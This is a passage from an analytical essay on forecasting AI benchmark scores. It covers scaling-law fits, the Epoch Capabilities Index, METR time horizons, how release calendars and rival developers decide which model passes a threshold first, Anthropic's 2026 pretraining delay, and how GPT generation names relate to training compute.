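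GPT-4's mixed results fit a wider pattern. According to Pimpale and colleagues, David Owen's 2024 study of BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, found that compute predicted the average score across tasks but not the scores on individual tasks. This would be expected if each task has its own quirks, because forecasts that are too high on some tasks and too low on others largely cancel out in the average. The errors don't cancel this way when forecasting a single benchmark, so the forecast should have a wider interval than a good fit to an average would suggest.

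### A shared scale of capability

If scores on most benchmarks rise and fall together, a forecaster can use scores on the others to help predict the one in question. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) tested how far this is true, using the scores of 77 openly available models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. A family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trains in the same way. The first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, accounted for nearly 80% of that variation, and the top three components together accounted for about 97%.

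Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues therefore split the old compute model into two equations, here in simplified form with a single capability number *S*:

$$S = \theta_f \log(\text{compute}) + \nu_f, \qquad \text{logit}(\text{score}) = \alpha + \beta S$$

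Each family *f* has its own constants *θ* and *ν*, while *α* and *β* depend on the benchmark and are the same for every family. A curve of this kind, fitted to models weaker than GPT-3.5, could predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, meaning a model that carries out a multi-step task with software tools.

Forecasters can't apply these equations directly to a generation that doesn't exist yet. Pimpale and colleagues point out that a new family's constants are unknown until somebody has tested some of its models. Developers have also stopped publishing the training compute of most leading models. Forecasters can avoid both problems by predicting the capability of the best model on a given date, whichever family it comes from.

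### From date to capability to score

Pimpale and colleagues do this in two steps. They first fit a straight line to the capability of each record-holding model against its release date. Their main measure of capability is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. The second step is an S-curve from Elo to the benchmark score, with every available model included and not only the record holders:

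$$\text{Elo} = k_0 + k_1 t, \qquad \text{logit}(s) = h_0 + h_1\,\text{Elo}$$

Putting the first equation into the second gives a straight line in time again, with slope *b* = *h*₁*k*₁. The model is still logistic, but its slope is now the product of two factors estimated from different data. This helps most with a new benchmark, which may have only two or three dated records, too few to fit a trend. If testers have run a dozen older and weaker models on it, those models' scores are enough to fit the S-curve.

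To test whether the indirect approach improved the forecasts, they ran the methods on past data from 38 models and six benchmarks. They split the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the record scores in the next one. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
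|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods both use the release date to predict a measure of general capability, then use that measure to predict the benchmark score. The release date works well only for predicting the record score. For individual models, compute was the better predictor, since weak models also come out every month. An error of 9.5 points is also sizable, since on a curve that rises by 2 logits a year, it shifts the date of an 85% score by about four and a half months. The test covered short periods, some of only two months, so it gives little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

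### How the two-step forecasts turned out

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast performance on three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults), Cybench (computer security challenges) and RE-Bench (research engineering problems in machine learning). They made a low-elicitation forecast from runs with a simple set of tools, and a high-elicitation forecast that also used the best results on public leaderboards. Results from the two sources could differ widely. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools and 62.2% in the best public system.

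| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |

The high-elicitation forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. (Elsewhere in the paper the SWE-bench figures are 55% and 85%, which would make that miss smaller.) The scores are on different parts of their curves, so comparing the errors in time is fairer. The forecast dates for 90% imply that scores rise by roughly 1.7 or 1.8 logits a year on both tests. At that rate, SWE-bench Verified scores were about three months behind the forecast and Cybench scores were about six months ahead.

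Two benchmarks are too few to show whether the method is biased in one direction, but each miss has a plausible explanation. The paper notes that few people had yet put much work into elicitation on Cybench, so the high-elicitation curve for that benchmark started too low. It also warns that progress might be faster than forecast because nearly all of its data came from models that predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For SWE-bench Verified, the paper assumes a ceiling of 100%. If some of the tasks are impossible to pass as written, the true curve flattens earlier, and the forecast would be too high even if the models had improved on schedule.

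They also used the curves to estimate when models would reach a fixed score. For RE-Bench, the target was 1, the level of human experts, and they made no high-elicitation forecast. The intervals are from the high-elicitation forecasts for the other two tests.

| Target | Low-elicitation date | High-elicitation date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | January 2028 | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
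| 90% on Cybench | June 2027 | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| A score of 1 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | None | August 2025 to May 2033 |

On SWE-bench Verified, differences in elicitation alone move the estimated crossing date by almost two years, about the full width of the interval. The RE-Bench interval covers nearly eight years because only eight models had scores. All the intervals extend further on the late side than on the early side, as expected when the date is calculated by dividing by an uncertain slope.

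### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Elo ratings measure capability only relative to the other models in the comparison, so a rating of 1,400 may not mean the same thing next year. A single benchmark stops separating models once they score near its maximum, which Epoch AI estimates tends to happen within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines about 40 benchmarks into one scale that covers a wider range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the method, which comes from the statistics used to compare the marks of school pupils who sat different exams.

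Each model *m* gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* on the same scale and a slope *α*:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C_m - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. All the capabilities, difficulties and slopes are estimated together from the table of scores. The zero and unit of such a scale are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

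The slope determines how long a benchmark takes to go from mostly unsolved to mostly solved. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, with WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. The index record has recently risen by 14 points a year, so at that rate the increase would take about eleven months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. Multiplying the slope by the yearly rise gives *b* in the logistic model, which is 2.9 logits a year for ARC-AGI and 1.1 for WeirdML.

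The forecaster first finds the capability score that corresponds to the threshold, then the date when the trend reaches that score. For 85% on ARC-AGI, the required score is 145.4 + 1.73/0.21, or about 153.7. According to Epoch AI's trend line, the best model should have reached that level in early November 2025. If the entry refers to the first version of ARC-AGI, as its difficulty suggests, this is eleven months too late, because the o3 preview crossed the threshold in December 2024. The error is this large even though the calculation uses a slope and a difficulty that Epoch AI estimated with later data. On the trend line, a typical record model of December 2024 would have scored about 29%. An index that mostly covers models on sale can't be used to predict the score of an unreleased model in a high-compute setting.

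The trend line gives 168.8 for 3 December 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 165.2 to 175.0 for the next record model. The trend rises 14 points a year, so a model at the low end of that interval would be three months behind the line, and one at the high end would be five months ahead. The line also describes new records, so the best model available on a given day can be below it. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, and no model in the data had beaten it by mid-August, when the line had risen to 164.5.

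### The acceleration of 2024

The rate of 14 points a year is recent. Epoch AI fitted the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025 with a line that could bend once, and the best fit had the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it, nearly twice as fast. These figures are rough because there were only 17 record-holding models. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date of the bend covers 17 months. When Epoch AI resampled the models 2,000 times, the bent line did better than a straight one in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised its extra parameters.

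Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date, and judged them by how well they predicted results up to six months ahead. Three of four measures of capability showed an acceleration. The most accurate fit used one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves were almost as accurate, so the data don't exclude a further speed-up.

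WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. It gives models five attempts to submit working code, without other tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't been training for such conditions. The measures that did accelerate lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can use those checks in training. This is a reason to use the faster trend for a test like FrontierMath, and to be more careful about using it for a test that needs a human marker.

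METR, an organisation that tests AI systems' capabilities, measures progress on a different scale, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half of the time. On METR's first set of tasks, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, and that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

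The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the revised set and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual differences between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down, which is about four months of progress at the newer pace.

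METR's results and the index both indicate that progress sped up during 2024, but they aren't fully independent evidence. Both rely heavily on programming tasks, which developers train models to do. If developers became better at preparing models for this kind of test, both measures would rise faster without an equal gain elsewhere. That possibility matters less for forecasting a benchmark score than for forecasting economic effects, provided the benchmark is a kind developers prepare for.

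### How the choice of trend moves the date

The invented benchmark rises by 2 logits a year while the index rises by 14 points, so the benchmark's slope is 0.143 logits per index point. With a ceiling of 95%, going from a score of 20% to 85% takes a rise of about 24 index points. The table shows how long that rise would take at each of the speeds that Epoch AI has measured.

| Trend in the index | Points a year | Years from 20% to 85% |
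|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 | 4.0 |
| All record holders before April 2024 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| Reasoning models since September 2024 | 14 | 1.7 |
| All record holders after April 2024 | 15.5 | 1.6 |

The two recent trends give crossing dates about two months apart. Using an old trend instead delays the date by one to two and a half years, more than any reasonable mistake about the ceiling would. Forecasts based on time horizons also depend on the choice of trend. The horizon has to double 2.6 times to get from 27 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work. That would take until May 2028 at the old pace of seven months per doubling, and until August 2027 at the new pace.

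A forecaster may also overreact to a fast result. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the old trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting more than that, with a median of 24 hours and a range of 15 to 40. She decided in March that this was much too low, after a new model was measured at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66. In November METR reported 27 hours, close to her original median. METR used newer and harder tasks for that measurement, so the comparison is loose, but one noisy result was weak grounds for giving up the forecast.

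For a benchmark with checkable answers, the newer trend deserves most of the weight. It has lasted for more than two years, and the older trend describes a type of model that no longer sets records. A slowdown still deserves some weight, because the acceleration came from a particular change in how developers train models, and the gains from that change may not continue at the same rate.

### Turning the curve into a probability

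To fill in the factor *P(C)*, the forecaster needs a probability, not just a date. Suppose the forecaster gives the invented benchmark a 30% chance of having a ceiling of 100%, a 50% chance of 95% and a 20% chance of 87%. Suppose also that the slope is normally distributed with a mean of 2 logits a year and a standard deviation of 0.5, which leaves room for a slowdown. Each ceiling then requires a minimum slope to meet a two-year deadline.

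| Score ceiling | Weight | Slope needed to cross within two years | Chance of that slope or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 | 1.56 | 81% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 1.73 | 70% |
| 87% | 0.2 | 2.48 | 17% |

Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives a *P(C)* of 63%. The same calculation gives less than 1% for a one-year deadline and 92% for a three-year deadline.

The one-year figure is too low to believe, given the 22% base rate for a benchmark's first year. The curve assumes a constant, though uncertain, slope, so it leaves out sudden jumps like the one on ARC-AGI-3. A rough fix is to take a weighted average of the curve and the base rate. If the invented benchmark is new and the base rate gets a fifth of the weight, the one-year chance rises to about 5%, while the two-year chance hardly changes, at 62%.

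## How irregular releases decide which model gets there first

A fitted trend rises every day, but outsiders see a new score only when a developer releases a model and somebody tests it. The first model observed to meet the threshold is usually the next one released after the trend line reaches it, so a forecaster needs a release calendar as well as a trend to name that model.

### The average wait for the next release

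Call the gap between two releases *D*. If capability is equally likely to arrive on any day of the calendar, the average wait until the next release is

$$E[W] = \frac{E[D^2]}{2E[D]}$$

where *E* stands for the average. For a developer that releases a model every six months, this is 36/12, or 3 months. A developer with gaps of 2, 2, 2 and 18 months also averages six months between releases, but its average wait is 84/12, or 7 months. The 18-month gap fills three quarters of the calendar, so capability has a 75% chance of arriving during it and then waits nine months on average. In the short gaps the wait averages one month, and 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.

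The same formula can be written as half the average gap plus a term for irregularity:

$$E[W] = \frac{E[D]}{2} + \frac{\text{Var}(D)}{2E[D]}$$

Because variance is never negative, uneven gaps between releases can only lengthen the wait. Here they add four months to the three-month wait expected under a regular schedule.

Whether to add this wait to a forecast depends on how the forecaster fitted the trend. Epoch AI fitted its line to record-setting models at their release dates, so the line estimates what a new record model would score if it came out on a given day. A forecaster who reads a crossing date off this line has to add the wait. A curve fitted to the best score available at the end of each month already includes the flat stretches between releases, so adding the wait would count it twice.

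### Giving each release a share of the probability

When the calendar is at least roughly known, the forecaster can do better than an average. A release is the first to pass if capability arrives after the previous release and no later than this one. With *F*(*t*) as the chance that capability has arrived by month *t*, and releases at months *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on,

$$P(\text{release } k \text{ is first}) = F(t_k) - F(t_{k-1})$$

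The invented benchmark from the trend calculations had an estimated crossing about 21 months away with a ceiling of 95%. Suppose the crossing date is normally distributed with a mean of 21 months and a standard deviation of 6. The chance that the capability arrives within two years is then 69%, close to the 70% calculated earlier for that ceiling. (The overall figure of 63% also allowed for other ceilings.) Suppose also that a single developer releases models at months 10, 16, 22, 28 and 34.

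| Release | Month | Capability has arrived by then | Chance of being first | Chance if the third release moves to month 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Second | 16 | 20% | 17% | 17% |
| Third | 22 | 57% | 36% | 60% |
| Fourth | 28 | 88% | 31% | 8% |
| Fifth | 34 | 98% | 11% | 11% |
| A later one | | | 2% | 2% |

Postponing the third release by four months raises its chance of being first to solve the benchmark from 36% to 60%, with no change in the capability trend. The added 24 percentage points come from the fourth release, which now follows only two months later.

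Postponing the third release from month 22 to month 26 makes that release much more likely to be the first to pass, but it also makes it much less likely that any model passes within two years. On the original calendar, the month-22 release is the last one before the two-year deadline, and the chance that some model passes by then is 57%. After the postponement, that chance is only 20%. If the forecaster thinks months 22 and 26 are equally likely for the third release, the chance that it is the first to pass is 48%, and the chance that some model passes within two years is 38%.

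If a developer gives several releases the same headline number, the chance that one of them is the first model to pass is the sum of their individual chances. The third and fourth releases together have about a two-in-three chance of including the first model to pass, whichever month the third one comes out.

### What the example assumes

The third model's chance of being first rises to 60% only if the developer keeps improving it during the extra four months. If the model is already finished and the developer is just holding it back, it comes out in month 26 with the ability it had in month 22. Its chance of being first then stays at 36%, and the fourth model's stays at 31%. News of a delay is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster knows whether the developer is still improving the model.

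The example also treats release dates as independent of capability. In practice, developers can release a strong model early to beat a rival, which shortens the wait, or delay it because it is strong, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. If companies tend to delay the models that improve most, the average wait will be longer than the formula gives.

Two simplifications in the example matter less. Every release in it is the developer's best model so far, whereas real release calendars include small, cheap models that have no chance of setting a record and shouldn't count as releases here. The example also ignores chance variation in test scores. A model whose true ability is exactly at the threshold will fall short in roughly half of all test runs, which shifts a little probability from each release to the next.

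### Adding a rival

Suppose a second developer releases models at months 13, 19, 25 and 31, halfway between the first developer's releases. If the second developer is *L* months behind, the model it releases in month *t* is as capable as the first developer's work was in month *t* − *L*.

| How far behind the rival is | Chance that the third release (month 22) is first | Chance that one of the rival's models is first |
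|---|---|---|
| Level | 20% | 48% |
| 1 month | 26% | 32% |
| 2 months | 31% | 16% |
| 3 months | 36% | 0% |

A rival three months behind never wins on this calendar, because each of its models only matches what the first developer released three months earlier. A rival with no lag wins almost half the time. Real gaps between developers are also about zero to three months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

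The distance also varies by subject. Astra led Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the software index, so a forecaster should average over several values of *L*. Weighting the four rows equally gives the third release a 28% chance.

Competition can reverse the effect of a postponement. Without a rival, moving the third release to month 26 raised its chance of being first to solve the benchmark from 36% to 60%. Against an equally capable rival, the same move cuts that chance from 20% to 5%, because the rival's month-25 model is released first. If the developer delays a finished model without improving it, the chance falls to zero.

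These figures give the factor *P(R | C)*, the chance that a particular developer releases the first passing model given that somebody has the capability in time. The first developer has a 34% chance of releasing the first passing model within two years against an evenly matched rival on the original calendar. Dividing this by the 69% chance that the capability arrives by then gives about 49%.

### The release record from 2023 to 2026

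The table lists the main models from three developers. Brackets show the number of months since the developer's previous listed model, where the dates are firm enough to calculate it. "By" gives the latest month in which a model could have been released.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4, 14 Mar<br>GPT-4 Turbo, 6 Nov (8) | Claude, 14 Mar<br>Claude 2, 11 Jul (4) | PaLM 2, 10 May<br>Gemini 1.0, 6 Dec (7) |
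| 2024 | GPT-4o, 13 May (6)<br>o1-preview, 12 Sep (4)<br>o1, 5 Dec (3) | Claude 3, 4 Mar (8)<br>Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 Jun (4)<br>Revised 3.5 Sonnet, 22 Oct (4) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 15 Feb (2)<br>Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11 Dec (10) |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, 27 Feb (3)<br>o3, 16 Apr (2)<br>GPT-5, 7 Aug (4)<br>GPT-5.1, 12 Nov (3)<br>GPT-5.2, 11 Dec (1) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb (4)<br>Claude 4, 22 May (3)<br>Opus 4.1, 5 Aug (2)<br>Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep (2)<br>Opus 4.5, 24 Nov (2) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 Mar (3)<br>Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov (8) |
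| 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 Feb (2)<br>GPT-5.4, 5 Mar (1)<br>GPT-5.5, 23 Apr (2)<br>GPT-5.6 Sol, by Jul<br>GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep<br>GPT-6.2 Astra, by Nov | Opus 4.6, 5 Feb (2)<br>Opus 4.7, 16 Apr (2)<br>Opus 4.8, 28 May (1)<br>Fable 5, Jun<br>Fable 5.1, by Sep<br>Opus 5.5, Sep<br>Fable 5.2, 9 Nov | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb (3)<br>Gemini 4, by Oct |

The waiting-time formula can be applied to the unbroken run of dates at the start of each column. These runs end with GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

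| Developer | Average gap (months) | Longest gap (months) | Average wait (months) | Wait if the gaps had been equal (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.1 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic | 3.2 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Google | 5.6 | 9.9 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

Irregular releases have therefore added two or three weeks to the average wait, far less than the four months in the invented case with gaps of 2, 2, 2 and 18 months. OpenAI's and Anthropic's longest gaps also came early. The average wait for an OpenAI model fell from about two and a half months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 to about one month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

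The forecast depends heavily on which models count. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 13 months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6, an average of 21 months. That average is the right figure if the question counts only new numbered generations, but it is far too long if any OpenAI model qualifies.

When a question counts models from any company, adding developers shortens the wait for the next release less than proportionally, because they tend to release around the same time. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 came out within twelve days of one another in November 2025, and GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day in February. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the three companies together released more than twice as many models as OpenAI did alone, but the average wait fell only from 32 days to 20.

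This bunching also makes it harder to predict which model will solve the benchmark first. When three strong models appear within two weeks, a small difference in launch dates can decide which is first, and forecasters can't predict that difference months ahead.

### How well people forecast release dates

Forecasts of GPT-5's release date were good in the last few weeks before it. On 12 July 2025, in Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5*, traders put the chance of a release before August at 24% and before September at 75%. That made August the most likely month, at 51%, and OpenAI launched the model on 7 August. If the August probability is spread evenly over the month, the traders' median was about 16 August, close to the final Metaculus median of 14 August. They still gave an 8% chance to a release in 2026 or later.

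GPT-6 was a harder test because people made the forecasts much earlier. Ten months before GPT-6 Astra came out, the median Metaculus forecast was March 2027, about 16 months away.

The forecasters still did better than someone who repeated the last gap between headline models. Adding that gap, 29 months, to GPT-5's launch gives January 2028, which is 16 months late, while the Metaculus median was six months late. The 16 forecasters evidently expected OpenAI to speed up, but by less than it did. The miss is mainly useful for judging how much uncertainty to allow. A forecast made ten months ahead was off by six months, which is as long as a whole gap between releases in the worked example.

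"Release" can also mean any of several dates. Schoon (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world's most intelligent and aligned model'*, reported on 3 September that OpenAI had started with a limited set of organisations and most people couldn't use Astra yet. Business customers and subscribers to the Pro plans began to get it a day later, according to Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. Moon (2026) reported on 8 October, in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, that access was being extended to every tier. Using the last date instead of the first would move the release five weeks later, from before the Metaculus forecasters' 50% interval, which began on 26 September, to inside it.

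### Models that exist before the public can use them

Developers always have a model before its release date, sometimes by months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. It announced o3's record scores in December 2024 and released a version of o3 in April 2025. Anthropic gave selected companies Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Fable 5, its first model of that class for general use, in June.

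Developers also use new models themselves before launch. When OpenAI announced Astra, it said the model had already helped solve open problems in mathematics, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated the same day, has a section on internal deployment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a prerelease test in which the models took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check.

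A forecast of public scores doesn't need to correct for a steady lag of this kind, because the forecaster fits the trend to released models at their release dates, which already include the lag. The forecast needs adjusting only if the lag changes. If safety testing used to take two months and now takes four, the next release will be two months later than the old pattern suggests. If a question accepts scores from unreleased models, however, the forecaster has to subtract the lag from the estimated date. For example, the o3 preview passed 85% on GPQA Diamond about seven months before any model on sale did.

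Access can differ between versions of one model, too. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and only approved organisations can use Mythos. The two could score differently on a test with many questions in those fields, and an outside tester may be able to run only Fable.

A release isn't always permanent. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, recalls that Anthropic had to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives. If a model is pulled before an independent tester has run it, the developer's own score may be the only one available, and a later release could be recorded as the first to cross the threshold.

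### Anthropic's delay and release pause

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

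Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that catch dangerous requests, had improved. It limited internal use of one model until it had done more tests, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security work. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

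A release pause holds back models that already exist, which gives rivals time to publish first but doesn't change the models' ability. A pretraining delay postpones a model that doesn't exist yet, so it should have little effect on releases in the next few months, which would come from models Anthropic has already pretrained. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be turning to later stages of training anyway. In that case, the delay would set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. The staff transfers are some evidence against this, because they are expensive and a normal training cycle wouldn't require them.

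Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days in the model used by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Lifland adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. Amodei had called six weeks "very substantial", but he compares the delay with the gap between competing companies, while Lifland looks at how much it changes the date on which dangerous capabilities arrive.

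Anthropic's other new commitment could have a larger effect. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei recommends, he estimates delays of about two months for the first milestone and three and a half to five months for the second. These delays accumulate because the wait applies to every new model, whereas Anthropic has delayed pretraining only once.

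In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) find that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is limited because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. These results are consistent with Lifland's, but they aren't independent confirmation because both come from the same AI Futures Project model.

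None of these estimates covers benchmark scores. A delay of a few days hardly matters for a question that any company's model can satisfy, but a six-week delay can matter a great deal for a question about Anthropic's next generation. If a model comes out six weeks late and is no better for it, its chance of being first stays the same as long as no rival releases a model in that time. But if a rival releases an equally advanced model in those weeks, that model will already have passed any threshold the delayed one can reach. Between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a random six-week window had about a 70% chance of including a new main model from OpenAI or Google.

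A forecaster should therefore expect Anthropic's next generation about six weeks later, assign some probability to a longer delay, and reduce its chance of being first by a larger proportion. Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which is a reason not to assume an indefinite halt.

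## What a generation name refers to, and how it changes

A forecaster can use a release calendar to estimate each future model's chance of being the first to solve a benchmark. A forecast about "GPT-7" also requires estimating which of those models OpenAI will call GPT-7, which is the factor *P(N | C, R)* in the opening formula. Trend lines can't settle this, and even a forecaster who predicts a model's abilities perfectly can get its name wrong, because companies often choose a product's name late in its development and can choose it for commercial reasons.

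### Numbers as steps in training compute

For several years OpenAI's numbers had a rough technical meaning. Lockwood, in *GPT-4.5*, quotes a member of the team that trained GPT-4.5, who described each major number as "a 100x increment". Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the same figure for the training compute of the whole-number generations before GPT-5. If *n* is the number on the label, the rule is

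$$\text{compute}(n) \approx \text{compute}(4) \times 100^{\,n-4}$$

If a whole version number represents a 100-fold increase in compute, half a number represents a 10-fold increase, since 10 is the square root of 100. GPT-4.5 fitted this pattern. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had tried the model before its release, wrote in February 2025 that it had 10 times the pretraining compute of GPT-4 (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). OpenAI didn't publish a figure, but Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* also estimates a factor of 10, based on guesses that the model was five times as large and trained on twice as much data.

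The rule let a forecaster estimate a generation's compute from its name, then predict its score from that compute. It also implied a schedule for new generations. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 34 months, which matches the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. At the slower rate that Pimpale and colleagues cite, a doubling every nine months, it would take five years.

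Even while the rule held, a higher number didn't guarantee a higher score. Karpathy found GPT-4.5 a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. On a coding test that Willison cites, GPT-4.5 scored 45%, while o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, scored 60.4%. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 "not a frontier model" in the first version of its safety document, but Interconnects noticed that the updated version lacked that line. *On GPT-4.5* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick's advice that "the model with the biggest number is mostly not the best" when choosing among the nine models OpenAI had at the time.

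### How GPT-5 broke the pattern

Under the rule, GPT-5 should have used 10 times as much compute as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI concludes that it very likely used less than GPT-4.5. The reason is post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a pretrained model. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to improve reasoning by spending much more compute on this stage. In Epoch AI's illustration, instead of spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, a developer could get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate and varies by benchmark.

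OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more experiments, data and time than the company had, with Anthropic ahead on coding and the public waiting for a model called GPT-5. Some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

The name "GPT-5" may also have moved from one model to another. Epoch AI believes that GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5, and Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, repeats a rumour that OpenAI had considered giving the name to GPT-4.5, o1 and o3. Fortune (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-4.5 as the last model built with the old pretraining method. If the rumour is right, somebody who made a forecast about "GPT-5" in early 2024, using what was known about OpenAI's next big training run, was forecasting GPT-4.5.

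GPT-5 also wasn't a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that sends each question to one of them. It lists six models and the predecessor of each. The fast one succeeds GPT-4o, the reasoning one succeeds o3, and a "pro" setting that runs several lines of reasoning in parallel succeeds o3 Pro. None of the six succeeds GPT-4.5. OpenAI keeps training the router on how people use it, so the same question sent to "GPT-5" could go to a different model a month later.

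Benchmark testers can avoid the router by calling the reasoning model directly, but they still have to choose a version. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports a record GPQA score of 88.4% for GPT-5 pro, which at launch was available only to subscribers on the more expensive plans.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, but larger training runs alone wouldn't restore the old rule of a hundredfold increase per generation. GPT-6 came 13 months after GPT-5, and at fivefold growth a year, the largest runs grow only about sixfold in that time.

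### How big a step GPT-5 was

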